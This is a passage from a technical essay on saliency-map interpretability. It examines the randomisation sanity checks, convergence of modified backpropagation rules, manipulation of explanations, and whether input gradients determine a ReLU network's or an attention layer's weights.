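$$\text{gradient: }\sum_i v_i\,w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i^\top y>0],\qquad\text{Guided Backpropagation: }\sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i^\top y>0].$$

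Both sums include only the filters active on the patch, which are those whose dot product with $y$ is positive. These filters point along $y$ on average, because their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel. In Guided Backpropagation, all the multipliers are positive or zero, so with many filters the sum approaches a multiple of $y$. In the gradient, the multipliers $v_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the components along $y$ cancel too, leaving random noise.

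A small example shows the difference. A network has four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each filter is used by two hidden units, one with output weight 1 and the other with output weight −1. The units cancel in pairs, so the output is zero for every input, and so is the gradient. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signals and adds up the active filters. On the input (2, 0) this gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), and on (0, 2) it gives (0, 2). Both maps reproduce the input, even though the network's output doesn't depend on it. With only four filters the reconstruction is coarse, since the input (3, 1) also gives (2, 0), but more filters would improve it.

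Nie and colleagues estimate that, for filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, at most on the order of 1,000 filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. The number needed grows with the number of weights per filter. A fully connected first layer on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights per unit, compared with 27 for the small filter, so by the same formula it would need over 5,000 times as many units. A sharp Guided Backpropagation map from an untrained network is therefore some evidence that the network has small local filters, which are a feature of its architecture, not of its weights.

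The proof extends approximately to deeper random networks. It does not apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent draws, but Nie and colleagues observed similar behaviour in VGG-16, a trained ImageNet classifier. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly with the choice of class score, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same across randomly chosen classes.

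### How backward rules lose the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in many other methods that modify the backward pass, including a popular variant of LRP. This variant keeps only positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{(a_iw_{ki})^+}{\sum_h(a_hw_{kh})^+}\,R_k,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For each layer, the rule multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector it multiplies into a multiple of one fixed vector. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

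Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts on the first of two upper units, as (1, 0), it becomes (0.7, 0.3) one layer down. If it all starts on the second, as (0, 1), it becomes (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, the two results are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). They differ by about 0.002, which a display that rescales the map would hide. The upper layers determine the starting vector, so their weights have almost no effect on the finished map.

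To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances at the top with two random vectors and propagated both down through VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images for each network. Under nearly all the modified rules, the two vectors ended up pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in most cases. The maps also hardly depended on the class. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the LRP variant on VGG-16 gave nearly the same map for both classes.

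Two methods, the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, do not converge. The basic LRP rule does not converge because it keeps negative contributions and equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged.

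The theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because that method's backward ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. The evidence for Guided Backpropagation comes instead from measurements and from the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Convergence is also slower in convolutional layers, where each unit receives input from only part of the image. Still, for the rules that converge, the weights of the last layer, which decides between the classes, have almost no effect on the map.

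### Disputes over the tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that maps should respond to the parameters but object to ranking methods by how much they respond. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the patches rated highest in each map and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which had scored badly on the randomisation test, did better on this one than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

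Part of their explanation concerns SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which is an excellent result on this test. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time, without using the network, would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good scores may also be partly due to noise.

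Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no choice of weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to the next layer. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group's exceeds it is about 3% at most. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers, even the class scores can stay similar. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the new scores remained clearly correlated with the originals.

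I find these arguments persuasive against fine rankings.

They are a weaker defence of the methods that converge, because Sixt and colleagues randomised the backward signal while leaving the network intact, and the maps still barely changed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between trained and untrained networks' maps to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network's map may well highlight it too, and the two maps will then be similar whatever the method. Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both the trained network and the images on which the test compares maps.

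To control for it, they built tasks in which a network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first group of classes. After fine-tuning, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while for an untrained network it highlighted both halves. The plain gradient did the same. In another task, networks had to identify either a digit or a shape drawn beside it, and the maps highlighted whichever one the network had to identify.

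The evidence is only example pictures, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on training. It is consistent with the convergence result, because the untrained network differed in every layer, including the early ones that these methods respond to. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad, because both methods meet it when the task is suitable.

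### How the tests have changed

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise on the score. This made gradient maps look much less sensitive to randomisation but hardly changed the result for Guided Backpropagation. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16.

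The other repair drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity rises:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of their scores. A method that always returned noise should score about zero, because its entropy would be equally high both times. Under this test Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 verdict. Yet purely random maps did not always come last, and no method was consistently best across the datasets and networks. Every method changed to some degree, so all of them pass if the question is only whether a map depends on the parameters.

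Other researchers have also applied the original tests to object detectors, which are networks that locate objects in a scene. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that maps for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, pass the tests.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that Guided Backpropagation, LRP's positive rule and similar methods all filter out negative terms during the backward pass, and that this brings the backward signal closer to the activations at each layer and finally to the image. Random weights do not disturb this process, so the maps survive randomisation. Zheng et al. therefore set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead, keeping only 0.25% of the input connections in a fully connected layer. The maps then lost much more of their content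 than under randomisation.

Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers can affect the maps. That reading seems too strong, since removing nearly all the connections probably creates the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. But the experiment does show that a map can be sensitive to one kind of weight change and insensitive to another. They also tested whether large activations keep the maps stable. Maps computed from only the smallest tenth of the nonzero activations in the higher layers looked the same as maps from the largest tenth, so activation size alone does not explain the stability.

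Their maps from a trained VGG-16 kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it, whereas maps from an untrained network kept both. Training therefore affects which parts of the image appear in the map, even when the method mostly reproduces the image. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless still repeated the 2018 verdict in July 2026, listing failure of the sanity checks as the typical fault of methods that modify backpropagation, with Guided Backpropagation as their example.

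### Maps that change while predictions do not

A map can also change when the network's predictions stay the same. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. Every probability stays the same on every input, but the gradient map for class $c$ changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret made this argument in a later paper, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020).

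The networks F and G from the previous section can serve as the scores of two classes. At (1, 2) the scores are 3 and 2, so the first class has a probability of 73%, and the gradient map of its score is (1, 1). Adding one hidden unit that contributes $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to both scores raises them to 13 and 12. The probability is still 73%, but the map becomes (1, 6). The second coordinate now seems to dominate, although the new unit does not affect the choice between the classes.

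Taking the gradient of $\log p_c$ instead of $S_c$ removes the problem, because $g$ cancels there too. But many published maps use the raw score. These maps contain information about $g$ that nobody could obtain from the probabilities and that is irrelevant to the predictions.

Other manipulations also work on maps of probabilities, because real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in real images, and a network computes $x_1+x_2$, which has gradient (1, 1). Adding $5(x_1-x_2)$ to the output doesn't change it on any real image, but changes the gradient to (6, −4). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that for any classifier there is another that behaves identically on the data but has arbitrarily different maps. The two classifiers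 compute different functions, but their outputs differ only on inputs that don't occur in real data.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training large ImageNet classifiers with an added loss term that rewarded misleading maps. This radically altered the LRP, Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps with little loss of accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) changed the image instead of the network and, according to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, could manipulate the maps with nearly imperceptible perturbations. Methods that need only query access are also vulnerable. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Sixt and colleagues, built a biased classifier whose bias does not show in LIME and SHAP explanations.

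In the altered networks, the maps do depend on the parameters and would pass a randomisation test, but they show the effect of a small change that somebody made to the weights to alter the maps.

### Why dependence is not disclosure

The randomisation tests compare a trained network's saliency map with the map from a network whose weights are unrelated. If the maps differ, the second network doesn't produce the original map, but the test doesn't show how many other networks would. For example, the networks $F_t$ from the previous section, with hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1\pm t\,x_2)$, all have the gradient (2, 0) at (2, 1) for $t$ between −2 and 2. Replacing all the weights of one of them with random numbers would almost certainly change that gradient, so the method would pass the test, but the map doesn't determine where in that range $t$ lies.

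A larger change in the map also doesn't mean that more of the network is recoverable. A program could compute a cryptographic hash of all the weights, a short code that changes unpredictably with any change in its input, and display it as a pattern of pixels. Altering a single weight would produce an unrelated pattern, so this "map" would do extremely well on the 2018 tests, but it would be practically impossible to work back from the pattern to the weights.

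Maps at other inputs can narrow down $t$. For example, when $|t|$ is greater than ½, the gradient of $F_t$ at (1, 2) is $(1,|t|)$, so the map there gives $|t|$. The sign of $t$ remains unknown, but changing it only swaps the two hidden units.

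## Which parameters the input-output function determines

Two input gradients were enough to find $|t|$ in the family $F_t$, but only for someone who already knew the network's form. No set of input gradients can reveal more than the gradients at every possible input.

That complete collection fixes the score up to an added constant. To find the difference in score between two inputs, one moves along the line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the changes:

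$$S(x)-S(x')=\int_0^1\nabla S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot(x-x')\,d\alpha.$$

For the network $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the gradient along the straight path from (0, 2) to (3, 2) is (1, 1) until $x_1$ reaches 2 and (2, 0) after that. The score therefore rises by $2\times1+1\times2=4$, from 2 to 6. The gradient does not exist at $x_1=2$, where the path crosses the boundary between two linear regions, but a single point adds nothing to the integral.

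The missing constant is the output bias. F and F + 5 have the same gradient everywhere, and knowing the score at one input is enough to distinguish them. Anyone who has the function can also calculate every gradient. All the gradients together therefore contain the same information as the function, except for one number per output, and they can't determine anything about the parameters that the function doesn't.

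### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues made this property of gradients a requirement for all attribution methods. Their axiom of implementation invariance states that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, regardless of how the network computes the output. A network may also have more parameters than its function needs, so training could end at either of two parameter settings with the same function, depending on the random starting weights. They consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which setting training reaches.

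Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses only gradients of the function, and LIME and occlusion satisfy it because they use only outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP to the list. None of these methods can distinguish networks that compute the same function. Networks A and B from the first section, which differ only in which unit has the bias of −1, get the same map at every input, so no calculation on any number of maps can show which unit has that bias.

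LRP and DeepLIFT violate the axiom. At each ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output, relative to the reference input, by the change in its input. At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), the sum inside A's outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In B the sum rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are (2, −1). Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule makes derivatives independent of the intermediate steps, but does not hold in general for ratios of this kind. The ratios cancel correctly along a single chain of units, but can fail to when several units feed the next one, as they do here.

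### Can a viewer decode the difference?

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* warns that attributions breaking the axiom may carry information about the architecture. So LRP could in principle reveal something that the function does not. Someone who knew that a network was either A or B could tell which from one LRP map at (3, 1), since LRP's scores for each network match DeepLIFT's there.

Without such a shortlist the map is much harder to use. The network

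$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac23\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

has no biases at all, yet at (3, 1) it has the same output as B and the same LRP scores, (2, −1). Maps at other inputs would separate the two. But a general decoding procedure would probably have to start from a guess at the architecture and from knowledge of the rule that LRP applied in each layer. And for the LRP variants that converge, the upper layers leave almost no trace in the map to decode.

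Guided Backpropagation also breaks the axiom. The previous section described a network whose paired units always cancel. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, but Guided Backpropagation gives it a blank map and gives the paired-unit network a copy of the input. A viewer can learn little more from this difference than that the paired-unit network has active filters.

Grad-CAM depends on the feature maps of one layer, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose an input has three positions, a single feature map contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ at each, and the score is their sum. A second network adds a feature map that equals 2 everywhere, subtracts it from the score at each position, and adds an output bias of 6 to compensate. The two networks give the same score on every input, but for the input (4, 1, 0), Grad-CAM returns (4, 1, 0) for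 the first and (2, 0, 0) for the second. A viewer could not tell from the second map why the second position is zero, because a network that computes a different function, the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-2)$, also gets (2, 0, 0).

Before it is enlarged to fit the input image, a Grad-CAM map has the same height and width as the feature maps of the layer it was computed from, so a 14-by-14 map shows that the layer's feature maps are 14 by 14.

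### Reordering, rescaling and silent units

Every ReLU network has many functional copies. Swapping F's two hidden units changes nothing, and neither does replacing its first term with

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+2x_2).$$

At (2, 1) the altered unit has an activation of 6 instead of 3, but it still contributes 3 to the score. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The number has to be positive because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, and each unit can be rescaled independently.

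The function therefore doesn't determine the size of an individual hidden weight. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a whole path, a fact that *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) uses in its analysis. In the example, the path from $x_1$ through the first unit still has weight $2\times\tfrac12=1$. Researchers call parameters identifiable if the function determines them up to reordering and positive rescaling, which is the most it can determine.

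Some networks fall short of this. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for F's two hidden activations, and add a second hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2)+7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-u_1-u_2-1).$$

Activations are never negative, so the first term is just F. The sum inside the second ReLU is never above −1, so that unit can never fire. Changing its incoming weights from −1 to −3 and its outgoing weight from 7 to 700 would not change any input gradient. The gradients give no evidence of the unit or of the extra layer, which only passes F along.

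Exact cancellation can hide more than this. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The difference between the two sides is $x_1+x_2-x_1-x_2=0$. At (1, 2) both networks output 3, but the hidden activations are 1, 2 and 0 on the left and 0, 0 and 3 on the right. An analyst who studied the first unit would conclude that it detects positive $x_1$ in one network and negative $x_1$ in the other. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) argue more generally in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* that interpreting a layer is more meaningful when the function has only one parameterisation, apart from reordering and rescaling.

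### When the function does determine the weights

F itself is identifiable among networks with two hidden units, meaning that its input-output function determines all the weights up to reordering and rescaling the units. Its gradient jumps by (1, 1) across the line $x_1+x_2=0$ and by (1, −1) across the line $x_1=x_2$, so each line must be where one of the two units switches on. The size of the jump is the unit's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. This is $1\times\sqrt2$ for the first unit and $\tfrac12\times\sqrt8=\sqrt2$ for its rescaled version. The jumps alone don't determine the side of each line on which the unit is active. But F's gradient is zero wherever $x_1$ is below $-|x_2|$, which is possible with these jumps only if both units are inactive there.

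*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to deep networks. The gradient jumps determine any continuous piecewise-linear function up to adding a linear function and a constant. The boundary where a first-layer unit switches on is a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two inputs. A second-layer unit's boundary can bend where it crosses a first-layer boundary, so when one boundary bends where it crosses another, the bent one usually belongs to the later layer.

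Their main theorem covers every fully connected architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units. Each such architecture has a nonempty open set of parameter settings that are identifiable among all settings of the same architecture. Because the set is open, any setting close enough to one in the set is also in it. Earlier theorems by Phuong and Lampert and by Grigsby and colleagues needed further restrictions on the widths, such as requiring that no layer be wider than the one before it.

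The theorem also gives the functional dimension, the largest number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the outputs. Formally it is

$$\max_{\theta,\,X}\ \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial f_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $X$ runs over finite sets of inputs. For the architectures in the theorem it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free rescaling. Reordering costs nothing here, since it offers separate alternatives and no continuous freedom.

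| | 2 inputs, 2 hidden units, 1 output | 784 inputs, 3 hidden layers of 100, 1 output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 98,500 |
| Biases | 3 | 301 |
| Hidden units | 2 | 300 |
| Functional dimension | 9 − 2 = 7 | 98,501 |
| From gradients alone | 6 | 98,500 |

In the small network, six of the seven numbers are the angle, position and jump of each of the two units' lines. The seventh is the output bias, which gradients do not show. In the larger network, rescaling accounts for only 0.3% of the parameters. In contrast to the examples above, the complete set of input gradients determines everything about the weights that matters to the function when identifiability holds.

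Determining the six numbers requires gradients at every input, or at least a search for the boundaries. A hidden bias affects the gradient only by moving the line where its unit switches on. If the line moves slightly without crossing any input whose map has been computed, those maps stay the same. So finitely many gradients can determine four of the six numbers, but can only narrow the positions of the two lines to a range.

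Scores are more informative here because they include the biases. If the viewer knows which units are active, seven scores suffice for F: three at inputs where only the first unit is active, three where only the second is, and one where neither is, with no three inputs on a line. For deep networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2022) give a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a finite set of outputs to distinguish the parameters from nearby settings. Checking them requires only backpropagation and computing the rank of a matrix. The two conditions differ slightly, so some cases may remain undecided.

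### Networks that cannot shrink but remain ambiguous

Grillo and Montúfar prove that a network with no spare units can still be unidentifiable, so spare units such as the silent one are not the only source of ambiguity. Their examples exist in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

The construction uses two units in the last hidden layer that are always active. Let $u$ and $v$ be activations from the layer below, which are never negative, and let the two units compute

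$$p=u+2v+1,\qquad q=2u+v+1.$$

Suppose the first output uses $p$ and the second uses $q$, along with contributions from other units. One could replace $p$ with $p'=p+\tfrac12q=2u+2.5v+1.5$, which is also always active, and have the first output use $p'-\tfrac12q$. This leaves the function unchanged, but no reordering or rescaling of units turns one network into the other. The four entries of a two-by-two matrix describe any such mixture. Rescaling the two units accounts for two of them, which leaves two continuous degrees of freedom that no input gradient could determine.

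Grillo and Montúfar count dimensions to show that some of these ambiguous networks compute functions that no smaller network can. The functions of the ambiguous networks form a set with two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. Removing any hidden unit lowers the dimension of the full set by at least three, so smaller networks cannot compute every function the ambiguous networks can. The ambiguous networks whose functions no smaller network can compute also form an open set.

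### Trained networks

Both kinds of network therefore occupy some volume of the parameter space, and a trained network could belong to either. Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open question. Their proof constructs very specific networks, in which the boundaries within each layer are nearly parallel and do not meet in the area of interest, and each boundary crosses every boundary of the next layer. With 100 units per layer, each pair of adjacent hidden layers must have 10,000 visible crossings. Grillo and Montúfar call this crossing condition relatively strong and expect identifiability to hold under weaker ones. The theorem does not imply that training leads to the identifiable set, so it does not prove that a given classifier's weights can be determined from its gradients.

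Even when a network is identifiable, its parameters can be hard to recover in practice. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result that, for any depth and at least three units in the first hidden layer, there are networks whose functions approach zero while their parameters necessarily grow without limit. Nearly equal functions can therefore have very different parameters, and a viewer who infers the weights from slightly rounded scores might be far from the true ones. They also point out that one can usually observe a network on only part of the input space. Their theorem gives a condition under which agreement on that part is enough to identify the parameters, and so to guarantee agreement everywhere. The condition fails for some sets of inputs. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, $x_1+x_2$ and $6x_1-4x_2$ agree on all real images but not on all inputs.

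The architecture is less secure than the weights, because the theorem on weights takes it as given. Grillo and Montúfar do prove that, for most architectures, an open set of networks compute functions that no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide. (Generic weights are those without exact coincidences such as the cancellation above. Almost all weights are generic.) The bends in the boundaries can therefore give a minimum depth under that assumption. For special weights even the order of the layers can be ambiguous. The function

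$$\min\big(0,\ \max(x_2-x_1+1,\,-x_2)\big)$$

has three creases that meet at (1, 0). For each crease, they give a network in which that crease comes from the first layer and the other two from the second. One of these networks has a single unit in its second hidden layer and the others have two, yet all three have identical input gradients wherever a gradient exists.

### Transformers

For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the complete results concern single attention layers. An attention head computes a query and a key from each token's vector, and the match between queries and keys determines how much each token contributes to the others. With one token vector per row of $x$, and leaving out a scaling factor, a head computes

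$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((xW^Q)(xW^K)^\top\big)\,xW^V(W^O)^\top.$$

In each attention head, the query and key matrices affect the output only through the product $W^Q(W^K)^\top$, and the value and output matrices only through $W^V(W^O)^\top$. One can therefore multiply $W^Q$ by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by changing $W^K$, and do the same with $W^V$ and $W^O$. This allows many more changes than rescaling each unit. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve a layer's function.

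Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. With this rotation in between, most invertible matrices applied to the queries no longer cancel with their inverses applied to the keys. Tran and colleagues prove that the only matrices that still cancel are those that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the freedom in the query and key matrices from 4,096 dimensions to 64, while the freedom in the value and output matrices stays at 4,096.

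Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates what share of the parameters in an attention layer without rotary encoding cannot be determined from the layer's input-output function. The share is about $1/(2H)$ with $H$ heads, which is half with one head and 6.25% with eight. Some biases have no effect on the output. For example, a bias added to every key changes all of a query's attention scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change.

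For a single self-attention layer without softmax and sequences of at least two tokens, *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) proves that any nonzero function the layer computes determines its query-key product and value matrix up to scale. Multiplying one by a nonzero constant and dividing the other by it leaves the function unchanged.

Nobody has extended these results to whole transformers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls the identifiability of deep non-linear attention models an open problem, even for models without skip connections or layer normalisation. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of deep models.

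Even when the function doesn't determine a model's weights, it may still constrain what the model represents. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves, under nondegeneracy assumptions, that models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant. This is plausible for language models, whose scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens are a linear function of far fewer final activations. The three-unit networks above have only one output and so lack that constraint. Their activations at (1, 2) were 1, 2 and 0 in one network and 0, 0 and 3 in the other.

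## Recovering weights and structure from many saliency maps

The complete set of input gradients can determine a ReLU network's weights, up to the order and scale of its hidden units. Nobody can compute a map for every possible input, so a practical method has to recover the weights from a limited number of maps. Milli and colleagues provide such a method for networks with a single hidden layer.

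### From jumps in the gradient to hidden units

Their network has $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and no biases:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_i^\top x).$$

Here $A_i$ is the vector of weights into unit $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight out of it. The gradient at $x$ is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the units active at $x$. Where a single unit switches on or off, the gradient therefore jumps by $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$.

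To find the jumps, the algorithm picks a random line through the input space and computes the gradient at both ends of a long segment. If the two gradients differ, at least one boundary lies between them. The algorithm then computes the gradient at the midpoint, keeps a half whose ends have different gradients, and repeats this until the segment is so short that it almost certainly contains only one boundary. The difference between the gradients at its ends is one hidden unit's weighted input vector, up to sign. The search resumes from there until it has found all $h$ units.

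The network $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ shows how this works. Along the line $x_1=2$, its gradient takes three values:

| Stretch of the line | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ below −2 | Second | (1, −1) |
| $x_2$ between −2 and 2 | Both | (2, 0) |
| $x_2$ above 2 | First | (1, 1) |

The jump at $x_2=-2$ is (2, 0) − (1, −1) = (1, 1), which is the first unit's weight vector. At $x_2=2$ the line crosses the boundary $x_1=x_2$, and the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (1, 1). This jump is (−1, 1), the second unit's weight vector with its sign reversed. Comparing only the two ends of the line would give (0, 2), which matches neither unit's weight vector, so the search must isolate each boundary.

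A jump of (−1, 1) could come from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ switching off or from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ switching on. To settle this, the algorithm includes both versions of every unit,

$$s_1\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+s_2\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+s_3\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)+s_4\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$

and solves for the coefficients using the network's outputs at $h$ inputs in one linear region and at the negatives of those inputs. F outputs 4 at (2, 1) and 6 at (3, 1), so $3s_1+s_2=4$ and $4s_1+2s_2=6$, which gives $s_1=s_2=1$. It outputs 0 at (−2, −1) and (−3, −1), so $s_3=s_4=0$. The result is F itself. Although this step uses outputs, the maps could supply them here, because a ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$. At (2, 1), for instance, (2, 0) · (2, 1) = 4.

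### How many maps the method needs

Milli and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ using $O(h\log(h/\delta))$ queries, each of which returns a gradient and an output. For a fixed $\delta$, this is $O(h\log h)$. The number of queries does not depend on the network's number of inputs. The logarithm comes from the repeated halving. If the algorithm fails, it reports the failure.

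This is close to the minimum number of maps. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,400 free parameters after accounting for rescaling, and each map provides 784 numbers, so no method could recover every such network from fewer than 100 maps.

The theorem assumes that every $A_i$ has length 1, that no two of them are parallel, and that they are linearly independent. The first two assumptions lose no generality, since one can rescale units and merge duplicates. Linear independence, however, limits the network to at most as many hidden units as inputs. It also rules out networks like the pair of three-unit networks in the previous section, which compute the same function with opposite signs, so no number of maps could determine the signs.

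The absence of biases matters as well. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that, for any finite set of test inputs, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden units that agree on all of them. Consider the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.53)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.54)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.55).$$

Consider a ReLU network with biases and a single input, whose output is zero everywhere except for a small peak between 0.53 and 0.55. At 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, its output and gradient are zero, just as they are for a network that always outputs zero. Choosing each input based on earlier results would not help, because the peak could always lie between the inputs chosen. For ReLU networks with biases, recovery can therefore be approximate or highly probable, but a finite number of maps cannot guarantee it for every network.

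### Reading off width and layer order

Jumps also provide evidence about the architecture. In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line crosses each unit's boundary at most once, so the number of jumps along a long enough line equals the number of hidden units that affect the output. Milli and colleagues' algorithm takes $h$ as given, but someone who did not know it could keep searching until they found no more jumps.

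Deeper networks need an extra step, because a line can cross a later unit's boundary several times or not at all. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording (2019) use the bends in boundaries to assign them to units and layers. A boundary that bends where it crosses another belongs to the later layer. They prove that the network's outputs are often sufficient to identify its architecture, weights and biases, up to the usual reordering and rescaling.

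Adding a second hidden layer to F gives an example. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ for F's hidden activations, let

$$K(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-3).$$

The last unit switches on where F reaches 3. Where both first-layer units are active, this boundary is the vertical line $x_1=1.5$. Where only the first is active, it is the sloping line $x_1+x_2=3$. The two pieces meet at (1.5, 1.5), on the boundary $x_1=x_2$. Because the last unit's boundary bends there while $x_1=x_2$ continues straight, the bent boundary belongs to the later layer.

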